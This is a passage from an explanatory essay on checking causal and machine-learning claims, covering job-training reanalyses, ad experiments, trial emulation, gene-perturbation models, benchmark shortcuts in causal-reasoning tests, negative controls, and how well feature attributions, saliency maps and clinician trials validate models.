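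Imbens and Xu repeated the exercise with newer methods, including several based on machine learning. With the larger survey, the raw difference in earnings was −$8,497, but every adjusted estimate was positive and several were near the trial's estimate of $1,794. With the other survey, the adjusted estimates ranged from $4 to $2,420. After Imbens and Xu removed people who had no close counterpart in the other group, the estimates from that survey all became negative, while the trial's estimate for the remaining trainees was $306, though the samples were small enough for chance to explain that gap. Most of the estimates were also negative in LaLonde's original sample of men. Dehejia and Wahba's success seems to have depended heavily on one combination of trainees and survey.

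Even that combination was poor at showing who benefits. Imbens and Xu used the trial data to estimate effects for trainees with different backgrounds, and the estimates ranged from −$236 to $3,817. When they replaced the control group with the larger survey, the estimates ranged from −$5,667 to $7,102, and training appeared to harm more than a quarter of the trainees. An agency relying on the survey-based estimates could have got the average effect right and still turned away many of the people the training helped.

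Removing dissimilar people narrowed the survey comparison's range to between −$2,877 and $5,758. It also reduces precision less than the number of people removed might suggest. If researchers kept only 185 of the 15,922 men in the larger survey, one for each trainee, the standard error of a simple comparison would rise by about 40%, assuming earnings vary equally in both groups. The other 15,737 men add little precision because the small number of trainees limits it.

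LaLonde's surveys recorded only a few facts about each man, which may explain his results. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) used over 5,000 facts about each user. It examined 663 advertising experiments that Facebook had run in the United States, with a median of 7.3 million users each. Each experiment randomly assigned some users to a control group that could not see the ad. In the test group, 77% of users saw the ad, and the rest didn't because, for example, they rarely logged on or another advertiser outbid this one. The researchers ignored the control group and tried to estimate the ad's effect by comparing test-group users who saw it with those who didn't.

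They used two methods. Propensity score matching compares users who were about equally likely to see the ad. Double machine learning fits one model of who sees the ad and another of who responds, then combines them so that small errors in either have little effect on the result. The researchers measured *lift*, the responses the ad caused as a percentage of those that would have happened without it.

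| Median lift | Trial | Double machine learning | Propensity score matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as filling a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

When the trial had found a statistically significant lift, the estimate from double machine learning differed significantly from the trial's result in 75% of cases, and the estimate from matching did in 91%. To see why small effects are hard to measure, suppose 105 of every 10,000 people who see an ad buy the product, and 100 would have bought it anyway, for a lift of 5%. If a method estimates that only 85 would have bought it anyway, the estimated lift will be 24%.

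Gordon and colleagues think the problem lies in the data, not the methods. Facebook chooses each ad in an auction that takes into account how likely the user is to respond, and it doesn't keep most of the details of its billions of daily auctions. The estimates were better for campaigns aimed at a broad audience than for those aimed at people who had already dealt with the advertiser. They were also better when few people would have responded without the ad, when the experiment was large, and when a smaller share of the test group saw the ad.

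Medicine has had more success, mainly by copying the design of trials. In *target trial emulation*, researchers write a trial protocol, including who may enter, which treatments it compares and when follow-up starts, and then look in existing records for patients who fit it. The RCT-DUPLICATE project emulated 32 drug trials in three US insurance claims databases. According to *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results Between Randomized Trials*, the project chose trials that mattered to regulators and whose main outcomes, treatments and entry rules could be measured in the claims. The correlation between the results of the emulations and those of the trials was 0.82.

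That sample is favourable. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, collected 106 pairs of trials and emulations from 49 studies and found a correlation of 0.58 between their results, and 0.83 among the 62 pairs in which the emulation closely followed the trial's design. A reanalysis of RCT-DUPLICATE had already traced much of the disagreement to three features of the trials: treatment that began in hospital, where claims data don't record it; a requirement that patients stop an existing drug when they entered the trial; and drugs that took a long time to work. In those cases the emulation had often estimated a slightly different effect from the trial, so some of the disagreement is not evidence of confounding.

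The improvement with close emulation is plausible, but the evidence for it isn't fully independent. Researchers first noticed the pattern after seeing the RCT-DUPLICATE results, and those trials are among the 106. Most researchers emulating a trial could also look up its result before they finished their analysis, and only 17 of the 49 studies had a publicly registered protocol.

"Agreement" can also be a low bar. Wang and colleagues report that 79% of the pairs agreed, by which they mean that

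$$\left| \frac{\hat{\theta}_{\text{emulation}} - \hat{\theta}_{\text{trial}}}{\sqrt{SE_{\text{emulation}}^2 + SE_{\text{trial}}^2}} \right| < 1.96$$

Here $\hat{\theta}$ is the logarithm of a ratio such as the risk of death with the drug divided by the risk without it. Suppose the ratio is 0.80 in a trial and 1.00 in the emulation, each with a standard error of 0.10. The formula gives 1.58, so the two count as agreeing, even though the drug appears to cut deaths by a fifth in the trial and to do nothing in the emulation. Averages across many studies can also hide disagreement. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies* pooled 29 reviews and found that estimates from observational studies were typically 0.92 times those from trials. But the two differed greatly in 43.2% of comparisons, and in 17.6% they differed significantly and pointed in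 opposite directions.

A trial also has limits as ground truth. Esterling, Brady and Schwitzgebel (2025), in *The necessity of construct and external validity for deductive causal inference*, imagine a court that sends reminder postcards to people it has called for jury service. A lottery decides who gets a standard reminder and who gets one that threatens a fine, and recorded turnout is higher among people who got the threat. The lottery shows that the second postcard caused the difference in that county, but not that the threat was the reason, because the second postcard also had more text. The court may also have counted excused absences as turnout, and the same postcard might do nothing in a richer county next door. The claim "threats increase jury turnout" therefore needs more evidence than the lottery provides.

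### Laboratory experiments

Biologists can build a test set of real average effects by changing a gene in thousands of nearly identical cells and measuring what happens. Developers have trained large neural networks to predict how a cell will respond to switching a gene on or off, hoping to replace some of these experiments.

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested five large models pretrained on data from many cells, along with two other neural networks. One dataset came from an experiment in which biologists had switched on 100 genes one at a time and 124 pairs of genes together. The networks trained on all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the effects of the other pairs. The researchers compared them with an additive rule that has nothing to learn from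 pairs at all:

$$\hat{\Delta}_{AB} = \Delta_A + \Delta_B$$

Here $\Delta_A$ is the change in the activity of the cell's genes, on a logarithmic scale, after switching on gene A alone. If switching on A raises the activity of some third gene by 1.0 and switching on B raises it by 0.5, the rule predicts a rise of 1.5 for both together. Every network had a larger error than this rule. For genes that nobody had changed in the training data, none of the networks consistently predicted the effects better than a simple linear model or even the average of the changes seen in training.

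Miller, Mejia and colleagues (2025) reply in *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*. Most genes hardly react to a given change, so an error averaged over all of them can make a useless prediction look good. They found that deep models beat baselines such as the average response on measures that give more weight to the genes that do react. This is a good reason not to conclude that the networks learned nothing. It is a weaker answer to the result on pairs, because the additive rule uses the measured effect of each gene, so it is not an uninformative baseline. A biologist who has those measurements can apply the rule without training a model.

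Even an accurate prediction here would describe only one type of cell in a dish. A drug developer would need further evidence to know what the same change would do in a patient.

### Simulators

In a simulation, researchers can run the same case with and without the treatment to get the true effect for each individual. Van Aalst and colleagues did this in their dose and blood pressure example, which is how they knew that the best-fitting regression had the wrong sign. But a simulation tests a method only under the assumptions its programmers made.

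Tests of causal reasoning in language models have the same limitation. CLadder, a popular benchmark from 2023, generates yes-or-no questions from templates. Each question contains invented causes and effects and some probabilities, and the task might be to work out whether an action would make an outcome more likely. CLadder computes the right answer from its own causal model. It can generate new questions at any time, so a language model can't have memorised them. Recent models often get over 90% right.

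Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, generated 9,866 new questions and found that many could be answered using simple patterns. For questions about average effects, it was nearly always enough to compare the first two probabilities and check whether the question said "increase" or "decrease". This rule would fail if CLadder produced many cases like the hospital drug from the previous section, which helped patients even though those who took it died more often. A random forest, a much simpler kind of model, got 87% right using only surface features of the text.

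The researchers then deleted the parts of the questions that describe what causes what. A correct causal calculation is impossible without those parts, but the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When the researchers removed some or all of the stated probabilities, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. On one question, a model went from always right to almost always wrong when the researchers deleted "hard" from "hard-working".

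Clarke and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the models had seen CLadder questions in training and learned the patterns. They show that training can have this effect, since four models that had probably not seen the benchmark scored between 52% and 64% before training on 2,000 examples and above 80% afterwards. They can't confirm that this happened with the leading models, because developers don't publish those models' training data. A model might also guess the missing causes from the variable names, for example that smoking causes cancer rather than the reverse.

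On CounterBench, a similar benchmark by another team, the leading language models scored about 50%, no better than chance, while the random forest trained on CLadder scored 79%. If the language models had learned the same patterns as the forest, those patterns should have helped them on CounterBench too, so it remains unclear how they do so well on CLadder. Whatever the explanation, anyone who reports a high score on generated questions should also report the score of a simple model trained on questions from the same generator, just as a radiology team should test what a model can predict from a patient's age and sex alone.

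Wilke (2026), in *Instrumented data for causal scientific machine learning*, proposes building the simulator around each real case. Suppose an engineer photographs a metal bracket. Software estimates its shape, material and load, sets up the equations for the forces in it, and computes the stress. Each *instrumented* data point then contains six things:

- the original observation, such as the photograph;
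- the physical model, including the equations and the software that solves them;
- outside factors that affected the observation, such as the lighting;
- the computed response of the whole object;
- the quantity of interest, such as the greatest stress;
- a record of the checks on the model.

The engineer doubles the load and reruns the calculation to find out what would happen. This is an intervention, $do(\theta_j = \theta_j^*)$, on a parameter $\theta_j$ of the model. A developer could use many such runs to test whether a learned model responds correctly to changes in load or material.

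The answer is exact for the simulated bracket, but it can still be wrong for the real one. Suppose the real bracket has a cross-section of 10 square millimetres and carries 1,000 newtons, so the stress is 100 megapascals. The metal yields at 220 megapascals. If the software misjudges the cross-section as 8 square millimetres, it will compute a stress of 125 megapascals. It will correctly predict that doubling the load doubles the stress, but it will put the new stress at 250 megapascals instead of 200 and wrongly warn that the bracket will bend. Wilke acknowledges this problem and notes that the uncertainty the software reports for a single photograph is its own estimate, which nobody has checked against measurements.

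Wilke's paper is a proposal and reports no experiments. It also suggests that language models might learn causal reasoning from fewer examples if the examples were instrumented, and offers CLadder-style questions as one way to test this. Given the results of Clarke and colleagues, those questions would be a poor test.

### Negative controls and sensitivity analysis

Researchers often have no trial, laboratory or simulator to check against. In that case, they can apply their method to an outcome that the treatment could not have affected. This is a *negative control*, or placebo test. If the method finds an effect anyway, something is wrong with the comparison.

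LaLonde's data provide a good example. The training started after 1975, so it can't have changed anybody's earnings in that year, and the true effect on them is zero. Imbens and Xu tested their methods as follows:

1. They made 1975 earnings the outcome, and removed 1975 earnings and employment from the list of features to adjust for.
2. They kept the other features, such as age, schooling and earnings in 1974.
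3. They ran the same methods as before, on the full samples and again after removing people without a close counterpart.
4. They compared the estimates with zero.

In the trial, the trainees had earned about $1,530 in 1975 and the control group $1,270, a gap small enough to be due to chance. The men in the larger survey had earned $13,650, so the raw "effect" of future training on past earnings was about −$12,100. Adjustment should have brought this close to zero, but every method still gave a large negative estimate, even after the researchers removed the people without close counterparts.

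Several of the same methods had come close to the trial's $1,794 when the outcome was 1978 earnings. Without the trial, a researcher would have seen plausible estimates that roughly agreed, and only the negative control would have given a reason to doubt them.

Those estimates could still be right even though the test failed. The main analysis adjusted for 1975 earnings and the test could not, so the test may have failed because it lacked that information. It may also have failed because of something nobody recorded, such as perseverance, in which case the main analysis has the same flaw. Passing the test wouldn't prove the estimates right, since a hidden factor could affect later earnings without affecting earlier ones. The test is more convincing with a longer earnings history. Imbens and Xu also re-examined a study of Massachusetts lottery players that had six years of earnings from before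 the win, and that study passed.

*Sensitivity analysis* asks how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to change the conclusion. In a simple version, a hidden factor raises the risk of the outcome by $\gamma$, and it is more common in one treatment group than in the other by $\delta$, among people who are otherwise alike. If $\gamma$ is the same for everyone, failing to adjust for the factor shifts the estimated effect by

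$$\gamma \times \delta$$

At the hospital in the previous section, the drug appeared to lower the risk of death by 7.5 percentage points after adjusting for severity. Suppose doctors also withheld the drug from frail patients, and nobody recorded frailty. If frailty raised the risk of death by 25 points, and 40% of untreated patients were frail compared with 10% of treated patients with the same severity, the bias would be 0.25 × 0.30, or 7.5 points, and the drug would have no average effect.

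One can judge whether such a factor is likely by comparing it with severity, which the hospital did record. Severity raised the risk by 27.5 points and was 60 points more common among treated patients, so leaving it out shifted the estimate by 16.5 points. A hidden factor that shifted the estimate less than half as much could therefore erase the drug's benefit. Doctors could say whether they know of one. The calculation can't establish whether one exists, but it makes the concern about confounding specific enough to investigate.

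### Trials of the model in use

When an organisation acts on a model's predictions, the claim to test is that people do better as a result. Accurate predictions are poor evidence for that claim, partly because acting on a prediction can make it come true.

Public schools in Wisconsin have used a system that predicts which pupils are likely to drop out, so that staff can help them early. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) examined nearly a decade of its records and found that it sorted pupils well by risk. To estimate whether the system also raised graduation rates, the paper used *regression discontinuity*, which here means comparing pupils just above and just below the cut-offs between risk categories. These pupils are nearly identical, but the school sees different labels for them, so any jump in graduation rates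 at a cut-off is probably an effect of the label. The results suggested a rise of a few percentage points at most, and were also compatible with no improvement.

This doesn't show that the system failed, because the comparison applies only to pupils near a cut-off, and schools may have helped pupils on both sides of it. Even a perfect prediction doesn't help a pupil whose school has no effective support to offer. Perdomo and colleagues also raise an objection that a more accurate model would not have answered. They argue that the state could direct help just as efficiently without scoring each pupil, using only information about schools and districts, because much of the difference in dropout risk comes from where pupils go to school.

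A randomised trial can directly test whether using a model changes outcomes. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of 15,965 patients in Taiwan. A model estimated each patient's risk of death from an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. In the intervention group, doctors received a warning when the risk was high. Within 90 days, 3.6% of that group had died, compared with 4.3% of the control group. Most of the benefit was among patients the model had rated high-risk, as one would expect if the warnings were the cause.

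The estimated reduction in the death rate was 17%, but the confidence interval ran from 1% to 30%, so the true benefit could be very small. The trial also tested the warnings together with the doctors' responses to them, so a hospital where doctors already get dozens of alerts a day might see no benefit from the same model. The trial doesn't show how much the model's accuracy mattered, because any message that made doctors look at a patient again might have saved some lives. To find out, researchers could add a third group whose doctors get warnings from a simple rule, such as one based on the patient's age.

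### Stand-ins for expensive training runs

AI developers make causal claims about their own methods, for example that adding mathematics to the training data improves reasoning. The obvious way to test this claim is to train the model several times with the extra data and several times without it. This costs far too much for the largest models, so researchers run cheaper experiments instead. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) sets out what must be true for a cheaper experiment to produce the correct result.

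They call everything that goes into training a model its recipe, $\psi$. A treatment $a$ is a change to the recipe, and $y$ is the outcome of interest, such as a test score. The effect is the expected outcome with the change minus the expected outcome without it:

$$\tau(a, y; \psi) = \mathbb{E}[y(a) \mid \psi] - \mathbb{E}[y(\varnothing) \mid \psi]$$

Experiments take less computing power with a smaller model and a scaled-down recipe $\psi'$. This works if $\tau(a, y; \psi) = \tau(a, y; \psi')$. Researchers can often use small models to predict how average prediction error in training will fall as models grow. One team accurately predicted the performance of a model with 67 billion parameters from models trained with a thousandth of the computing power. The predictions are less reliable when the mix of training data changes, and small models provide no evidence about an ability that only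 appears in large ones.

Another saving is to keep the large model but replace the treatment with a cheaper one, $a'$. König and colleagues call such a proxy treatment construct-valid if

$$\tau(a, y; \psi) = \tau(a', y; \psi)$$

In privacy research, an experiment can measure a different effect from the one researchers want to know about. They want to know how much of a private document leaks out of a model that saw it during its main training. Repeating that training is too expensive, so they often take a finished model and train it further on the private documents, going through them several times. A model retains much more of the text it saw repeatedly just before the test than of text it saw once, early in a long training run. For example, including a document in the main training might raise an attacker's success at detecting it from 50% to 51%, while the further training raises it from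 50% to 70%. The 20-point effect is not a valid estimate of the 1-point effect. A developer who relied on it might make the model worse to prevent a leak that would hardly have happened.

No proxy will satisfy the equation exactly, but many decisions don't require it to. A team choosing between two sources of data only needs the proxy to rank them correctly. The definition is still useful because it ties validity to a particular outcome. For example, further training on mathematics might predict the same data's effect on test scores fairly well but not its effect on what the model memorises. Checking either equation requires the full experiment that the proxy replaces. A team can run that experiment on smaller models, but it then has to assume that any agreement with the proxy holds for the largest ones.

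For some questions, researchers can run a randomized experiment inside a single training run. They randomly select which documents to include in the training data and which to leave out, then compare the finished model's behavior on the two sets. The included documents go through the real training process, so no proxy treatment is necessary. But they all affect the same model, and training on one may change how well the model retains another. An ordinary trial assumes that treating one patient does not affect the others. Adding many test documents also changes the model, and in one case it lowered accuracy by up to 5%.

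## Use explanations of a prediction as evidence

The checks so far examine only a model's outputs. An explanation is an account of what in the input led to a prediction. With an *interpretable model*, a person can read the whole rule that produces the predictions. For other models, developers use a *post hoc explanation*, which a separate method produces after training. Both can suggest what a model relies on, but the suggestion is a hypothesis that someone still has to test.

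*Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that researchers trained to predict deaths in intensive care from a large set of hospital records, without choosing the variables first. Examining the model revealed that a visit from a priest strongly predicted death. The visits don't cause the deaths, so the predictions could be wrong at a hospital with different visiting habits. A developer can investigate this by deleting the visits from the records and checking how much the predictions change.

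### A readable model of pneumonia deaths

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) makes the strongest case for explanations. It describes an American project from the mid-1990s that trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. On one dataset, a neural network had an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, but the researchers decided not to try the network on patients.

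The reason was that a less accurate but readable model had learned a rule that gave pneumonia patients with asthma a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But a hospital that used the prediction to send asthmatic patients home would have taken away the care that lowered their risk.

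The network had presumably learned the same thing, and the researchers knew several ways to repair it, such as retraining it without the asthma feature. They decided against using it because they couldn't tell what else it had learned. It might, for example, have learned a similar pattern for pregnant women, if they had also received unusually aggressive care. They chose logistic regression, which had also picked up the asthma pattern but let them correct the weight by hand.

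Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a model designed to be both accurate and readable. It is a generalised additive model, the type that exposed the circular sepsis labels, with some pairs of features added:

$$g(\mathbb{E}[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $g$ converts the probability of death into log odds, $\beta_0$ is the intercept, and each $f_j$ is a curve that readers can view on a graph. The curves come from many small decision trees, so they can take almost any shape. Training fits the single-feature terms first, then adds the pairs of features that best explain the remaining errors. Readers can view each pair as a heat map. The pneumonia model had 46 single-feature terms and 10 pairs.

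To get a prediction, you read a height off each graph and add the heights to a starting value of −2.2, which corresponds to a risk of about 10%. Being 86 years old adds 0.35, and a fever above 41.5°C adds about 1. If every other term were zero, the total would be −0.85, or a risk of 30%. If the asthma term were −0.3, the same patient with asthma would have a predicted risk of 24%.

The researchers trained the model on 9,847 patients and tested it on 4,352. Its AUROC was 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression (0.843) and a random forest (0.846), so on these data the readable model was no less accurate. The asthma graph again showed a lower risk. An expert can redraw the graph so that asthma raises the risk, or delete the asthma term. Deleting it doesn't shift the average prediction, because each term averages zero over the training patients.

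In a model like this, the graph for asthma shows whether the predictions depend on it, without further testing. Changing that entry moves the log odds by exactly the height of the graph, plus the effect of any pair term that includes asthma. The graph doesn't show why it has that height. A reader needs medical knowledge to see that the asthma term is dangerous, and knowledge of hospital practice to guess its cause. Other graphs were equally odd. Risk jumped at age 67, and Caruana and colleagues suggest retirement as a possible reason. The heart-rate curve was flat from 40 to 120 because the records contained no values in that range; someone had apparently entered every normal heart rate as 0. A statistician who knew nothing about pneumonia might well have smoothed out the jump at 67 and left the asthma term unchanged.

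The records also lack information needed for the repair. Deleting the term treats asthmatic patients as average, but Caruana and colleagues say that their risk is much higher without hospital care. If nearly all of them went to intensive care, the data can't show how much higher. The safer model would probably also score slightly worse on a held-out test, because the asthmatic patients in it received the same excellent care.

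Everyone involved already knew about the asthma result, which weakens it as evidence for readable models. The new model's other findings are a better test. It gave a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, patterns the 1990s project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care, but they recommend investigating before editing the model's terms. They state the intensive-care explanation for asthma as fact, without analysing it in the paper.

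### When readable weights mislead

A person can read every weight in a model correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion if features are correlated. Take two blood tests, urea and creatinine, that both rise when the kidneys fail, and suppose that in the training data they are always both normal or both abnormal. Kidney failure adds 1 to the log odds of death. These three models make identical predictions for every patient in the data:

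| | Weight on urea | Weight on creatinine | Both abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Model 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Model 3 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

Someone reading the second model would think that creatinine doesn't matter, and someone reading the third would think that a bad result protects the patient. Real features are rarely perfect copies, but when they are strongly correlated, the data may only weakly favour one set of weights over another. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing a feature and retraining would change the graphs of the remaining features. The graphs accurately describe one model, but an equally good model could have different graphs.

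A readable model can also be too large to check in full. Caruana and colleagues built a second model, of hospital readmissions, with over 4,000 terms. It was about as accurate as the best unreadable model they tried, but 4,000 graphs are too many for anyone to study. They suggest sorting the terms by how much each contributes to one patient's risk and reading those at the top. That helps a doctor treating that patient, but it could easily miss a faulty term that affects only a few patients and sits a little further down the list.

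### Shapley values

For a model that nobody can read, *feature attribution* methods divide a prediction among the inputs. One popular family, SHAP, approximates the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing out a team's winnings. Let $v(S)$ be the model's prediction when it knows only the features in the set $S$. Feature $i$ then gets

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!} \left[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \right]$$

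where $N$ is the full set of $n$ features. This is the average change in the prediction when feature $i$ arrives, over every order in which the features could arrive.

Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk of death given no information about a patient, 20% given only her fast heart rate, 30% given only her low blood pressure, and 60% given both. Heart rate adds 10 points if it is included first and 30 if it is included second, so its Shapley value is the average, 20. Blood pressure adds 20 or 40, so its value is 30. The two values add up to 50, the difference between the final prediction and the starting one.

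Most models can't run with an input missing, so the method has to substitute something for it, and the choice of substitute can change the answer. In the earlier hospital example, half the patients were severe cases. Suppose every severe patient wears a red wristband, and a model ignores the wristband's colour. It predicts a 32% risk for severe patients and 9% for mild ones, an average of 20.5%.

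One option is to fill in the missing severity from patients with the same wristband. Knowing only that the wristband is red then gives a prediction of 32%, because everyone with a red wristband is severe. For a severe patient, the wristband adds 11.5 points if it is added first and nothing if it is added second, so it gets an average of 5.75 points of credit for a prediction it never affected. The other option is to fill in severity from patients picked at random. The wristband then gets zero credit, as it should, but this creates patients who don't exist, such as a mild case with a red wristband, and a more complicated model could make strange predictions for them. Anyone who reports Shapley values should therefore say which option they used.

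SHAP divides an image into patches and hides them in different combinations. With 50 patches there are about a quadrillion combinations, so SHAP tests only a sample of them. Sourget and colleagues allowed 1,000 evaluations when they applied SHAP to their X-ray and eye networks.

### Saliency maps

A *saliency map* colours each pixel by its importance to the prediction. The simplest kind uses the gradient, $\partial S / \partial x$, which measures how much the score $S$ would change if the pixel $x$ got slightly brighter. The gradient can miss a feature that has had its full effect. If the score rises one-for-one with brightness until the brightness reaches 1 and then stays level, a pixel with a brightness of 2 has a gradient of zero, although it has raised the score by 1.

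*Integrated gradients* deals with this by adding up the gradient along a path from a blank image $b$ to the real one. If $S'_i$ is the gradient for pixel $i$, that pixel gets

$$A_i = (x_i - b_i) \int_0^1 S'_i\big(b + t\,(x - b)\big)\, dt$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so it averages 0.5 and the pixel gets 2 × 0.5, or 1. Other methods change the gradient differently. SmoothGrad averages the maps of many noisy copies of an image. Grad-CAM uses gradients at a late layer of the network, so it produces a blurry map of regions. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as it works back through the network, which gives crisp pictures.

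A saliency map can look crisp without being faithful to the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether such maps depend on the model by replacing the learned weights of an object-recognition network with random numbers, starting with the layers nearest the output and working back until none of the learned weights remained. A map that explains what the network has learned should change as this happens. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps did, but those from guided backpropagation stayed almost the same.

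In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorised over 95% of their training labels but did no better than chance on new images. For networks trained on handwritten digits, integrated gradients still produced maps in which the digit was clearly visible. The method multiplies the gradients by the input, so the map is zero wherever the background is black, whatever the network does, and the digit's shape survives even if the gradients are noise. The signs of the values did change, but someone glancing at the map could easily have taken it for a sensible explanation. Adebayo and colleagues also found that an edge detector, which uses no model, produces strikingly similar pictures.

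*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome of the random-weight test depends on the images. It used pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the label, so a good map had to highlight that object and not the other. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed this version. Guided backpropagation's failure in 2018 therefore doesn't prove that it is useless for every task, though a developer would want to see it pass on images like her own.

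Researchers still use this check. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new kind of image classifier, found that the maps changed when the weights did, and concluded that the highlighted regions are the ones the model actually uses. The check can show that a map depends on the weights, but it doesn't support that conclusion, because such a map could still highlight the wrong region.

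### Cues nobody suspected

To be useful for validation, an explanation should reveal a shortcut to someone who wasn't looking for it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by planting shortcuts in training images. In one experiment, they added a hospital's tag to the hand X-rays of all children below the age of puberty and trained a network to estimate bone age. Other networks learned from images with a striped pattern or a blurred background.

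The researchers confirmed the shortcut without using explanations. They added the cue to images that the network had not assigned to the target class, then counted how many it now assigned to that class. They called a network "spurious" if the share was above 85% and "normal" if it was below 10%. They then scored the similarity of pairs of maps, where 1 means identical and 0.2 to 0.4 counts as weak.

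When an X-ray contained the tag, the gradient map of the spurious network had a similarity of 0.65 to an ideal map that marked only the tag. The map of the normal network, which ignored the tag, scored 0.56, so a developer who saw a bright patch on the tag could hardly have told the two networks apart. Guided backpropagation had the highest score for the spurious network, at 0.81, but also for the normal network, at 0.61, where it wrongly marked the tag. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur, even when the researchers knew about it.

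On images without the tag, the gradient maps of the two networks had a similarity of 0.37, so the maps did differ. This helps little in practice, because a developer has no normal version of her network for comparison, and a map of an untagged image can't highlight a tag. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, proposes another way to score explanations from spurious and normal models, and argues that some methods may detect unknown cues. But a person looking at the map may not be able to interpret a difference that a statistic can detect.

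Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), and these are the median answers:

| | No explanation | SmoothGrad | Concept scores | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal model, no warning | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Normal model, warned of cues | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
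| Spurious model, no warning | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Spurious model, warned of cues | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

Concept scores measure how strongly a prediction depends on a concept the user supplies, such as "stripes". The last column covers people who saw the training images that most influenced a prediction. Without a warning, explanations made people neutral about the spurious model. The only group that rejected it had both a warning and concept scores, which require the user to name the suspected concept in advance.

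More recent work relies less on people looking at single maps. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit of a whole test set. Suppose a hospital fears that its Alzheimer's model uses signs of the patient's sex in brain scans. It trains a second Alzheimer's model on data balanced by sex, and a third model to recognise sex. For each model, it ranks brain regions by their average importance. If the first model's ranking resembles the sex model's more than the balanced model's does, that suggests a shortcut, even if no radiologist can see the cue. The resemblance was greater when sex and diagnosis were more strongly linked in the training data. The audit still requires that someone suspects sex and that the data record it, and it depends on the maps being reasonably faithful. Its evidence is a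 correlation, but the researchers also weakened the suspected regions in the images and found smaller performance gaps between groups, which is closer to a real test.

### Trials with doctors

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether an explanation helps a doctor notice when a model is wrong, as many people hope. The randomised study included 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. According to The Hospitalist, each saw nine descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether they had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some cases came with a model's predictions. For those cases, 226 randomly chosen participants also saw heat maps of the chest X-ray, while the other 231 saw only the predictions.

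Some of the models were deliberately biased. One predicted pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older, and its heat map highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the participants were right about 73% of the time on their own. The table shows the change from that baseline in percentage points. Its last figure comes from AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

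| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | about −9 |

The heat maps recovered only about two of the eleven points lost to the biased models. A heat map over the bones shows where the model found a signal, but the doctor has to work out that the signal was the patient's age. The pneumonia graphs had labels like "asthma", so a doctor knew at once what each one showed. The participants also read short case descriptions and could not examine the patient or experiment with the model, so the trial is stronger evidence against heat maps as a safeguard at the bedside than against developers using them.

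Smaller studies have mixed results, partly because they test different things. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, reports that 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with a model's predictions, and 88.5% with SmoothGrad maps as well. The gain from adding the maps was not statistically significant. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reported a gain from explanations but showed participants only correct advice, so it doesn't show whether explanations help people catch errors. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, by contrast, explanations of wrong predictions led some people to correct their own mistakes.

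The most favourable recent trial, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), tested written explanations by giving 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning from GPT-4 were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

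Part of that gain may come from better answers, since GPT-4 got 80% of the cases right when it wrote out its reasoning and 75% when it didn't. Spitzer and colleagues found that the step-by-step format still had an advantage after they adjusted for whether the model was right. The benefit was no longer significant when they kept only the cases where the model's answer and explanation were right in every format, or wrong in every format, but this also removed the cases where help mattered most.

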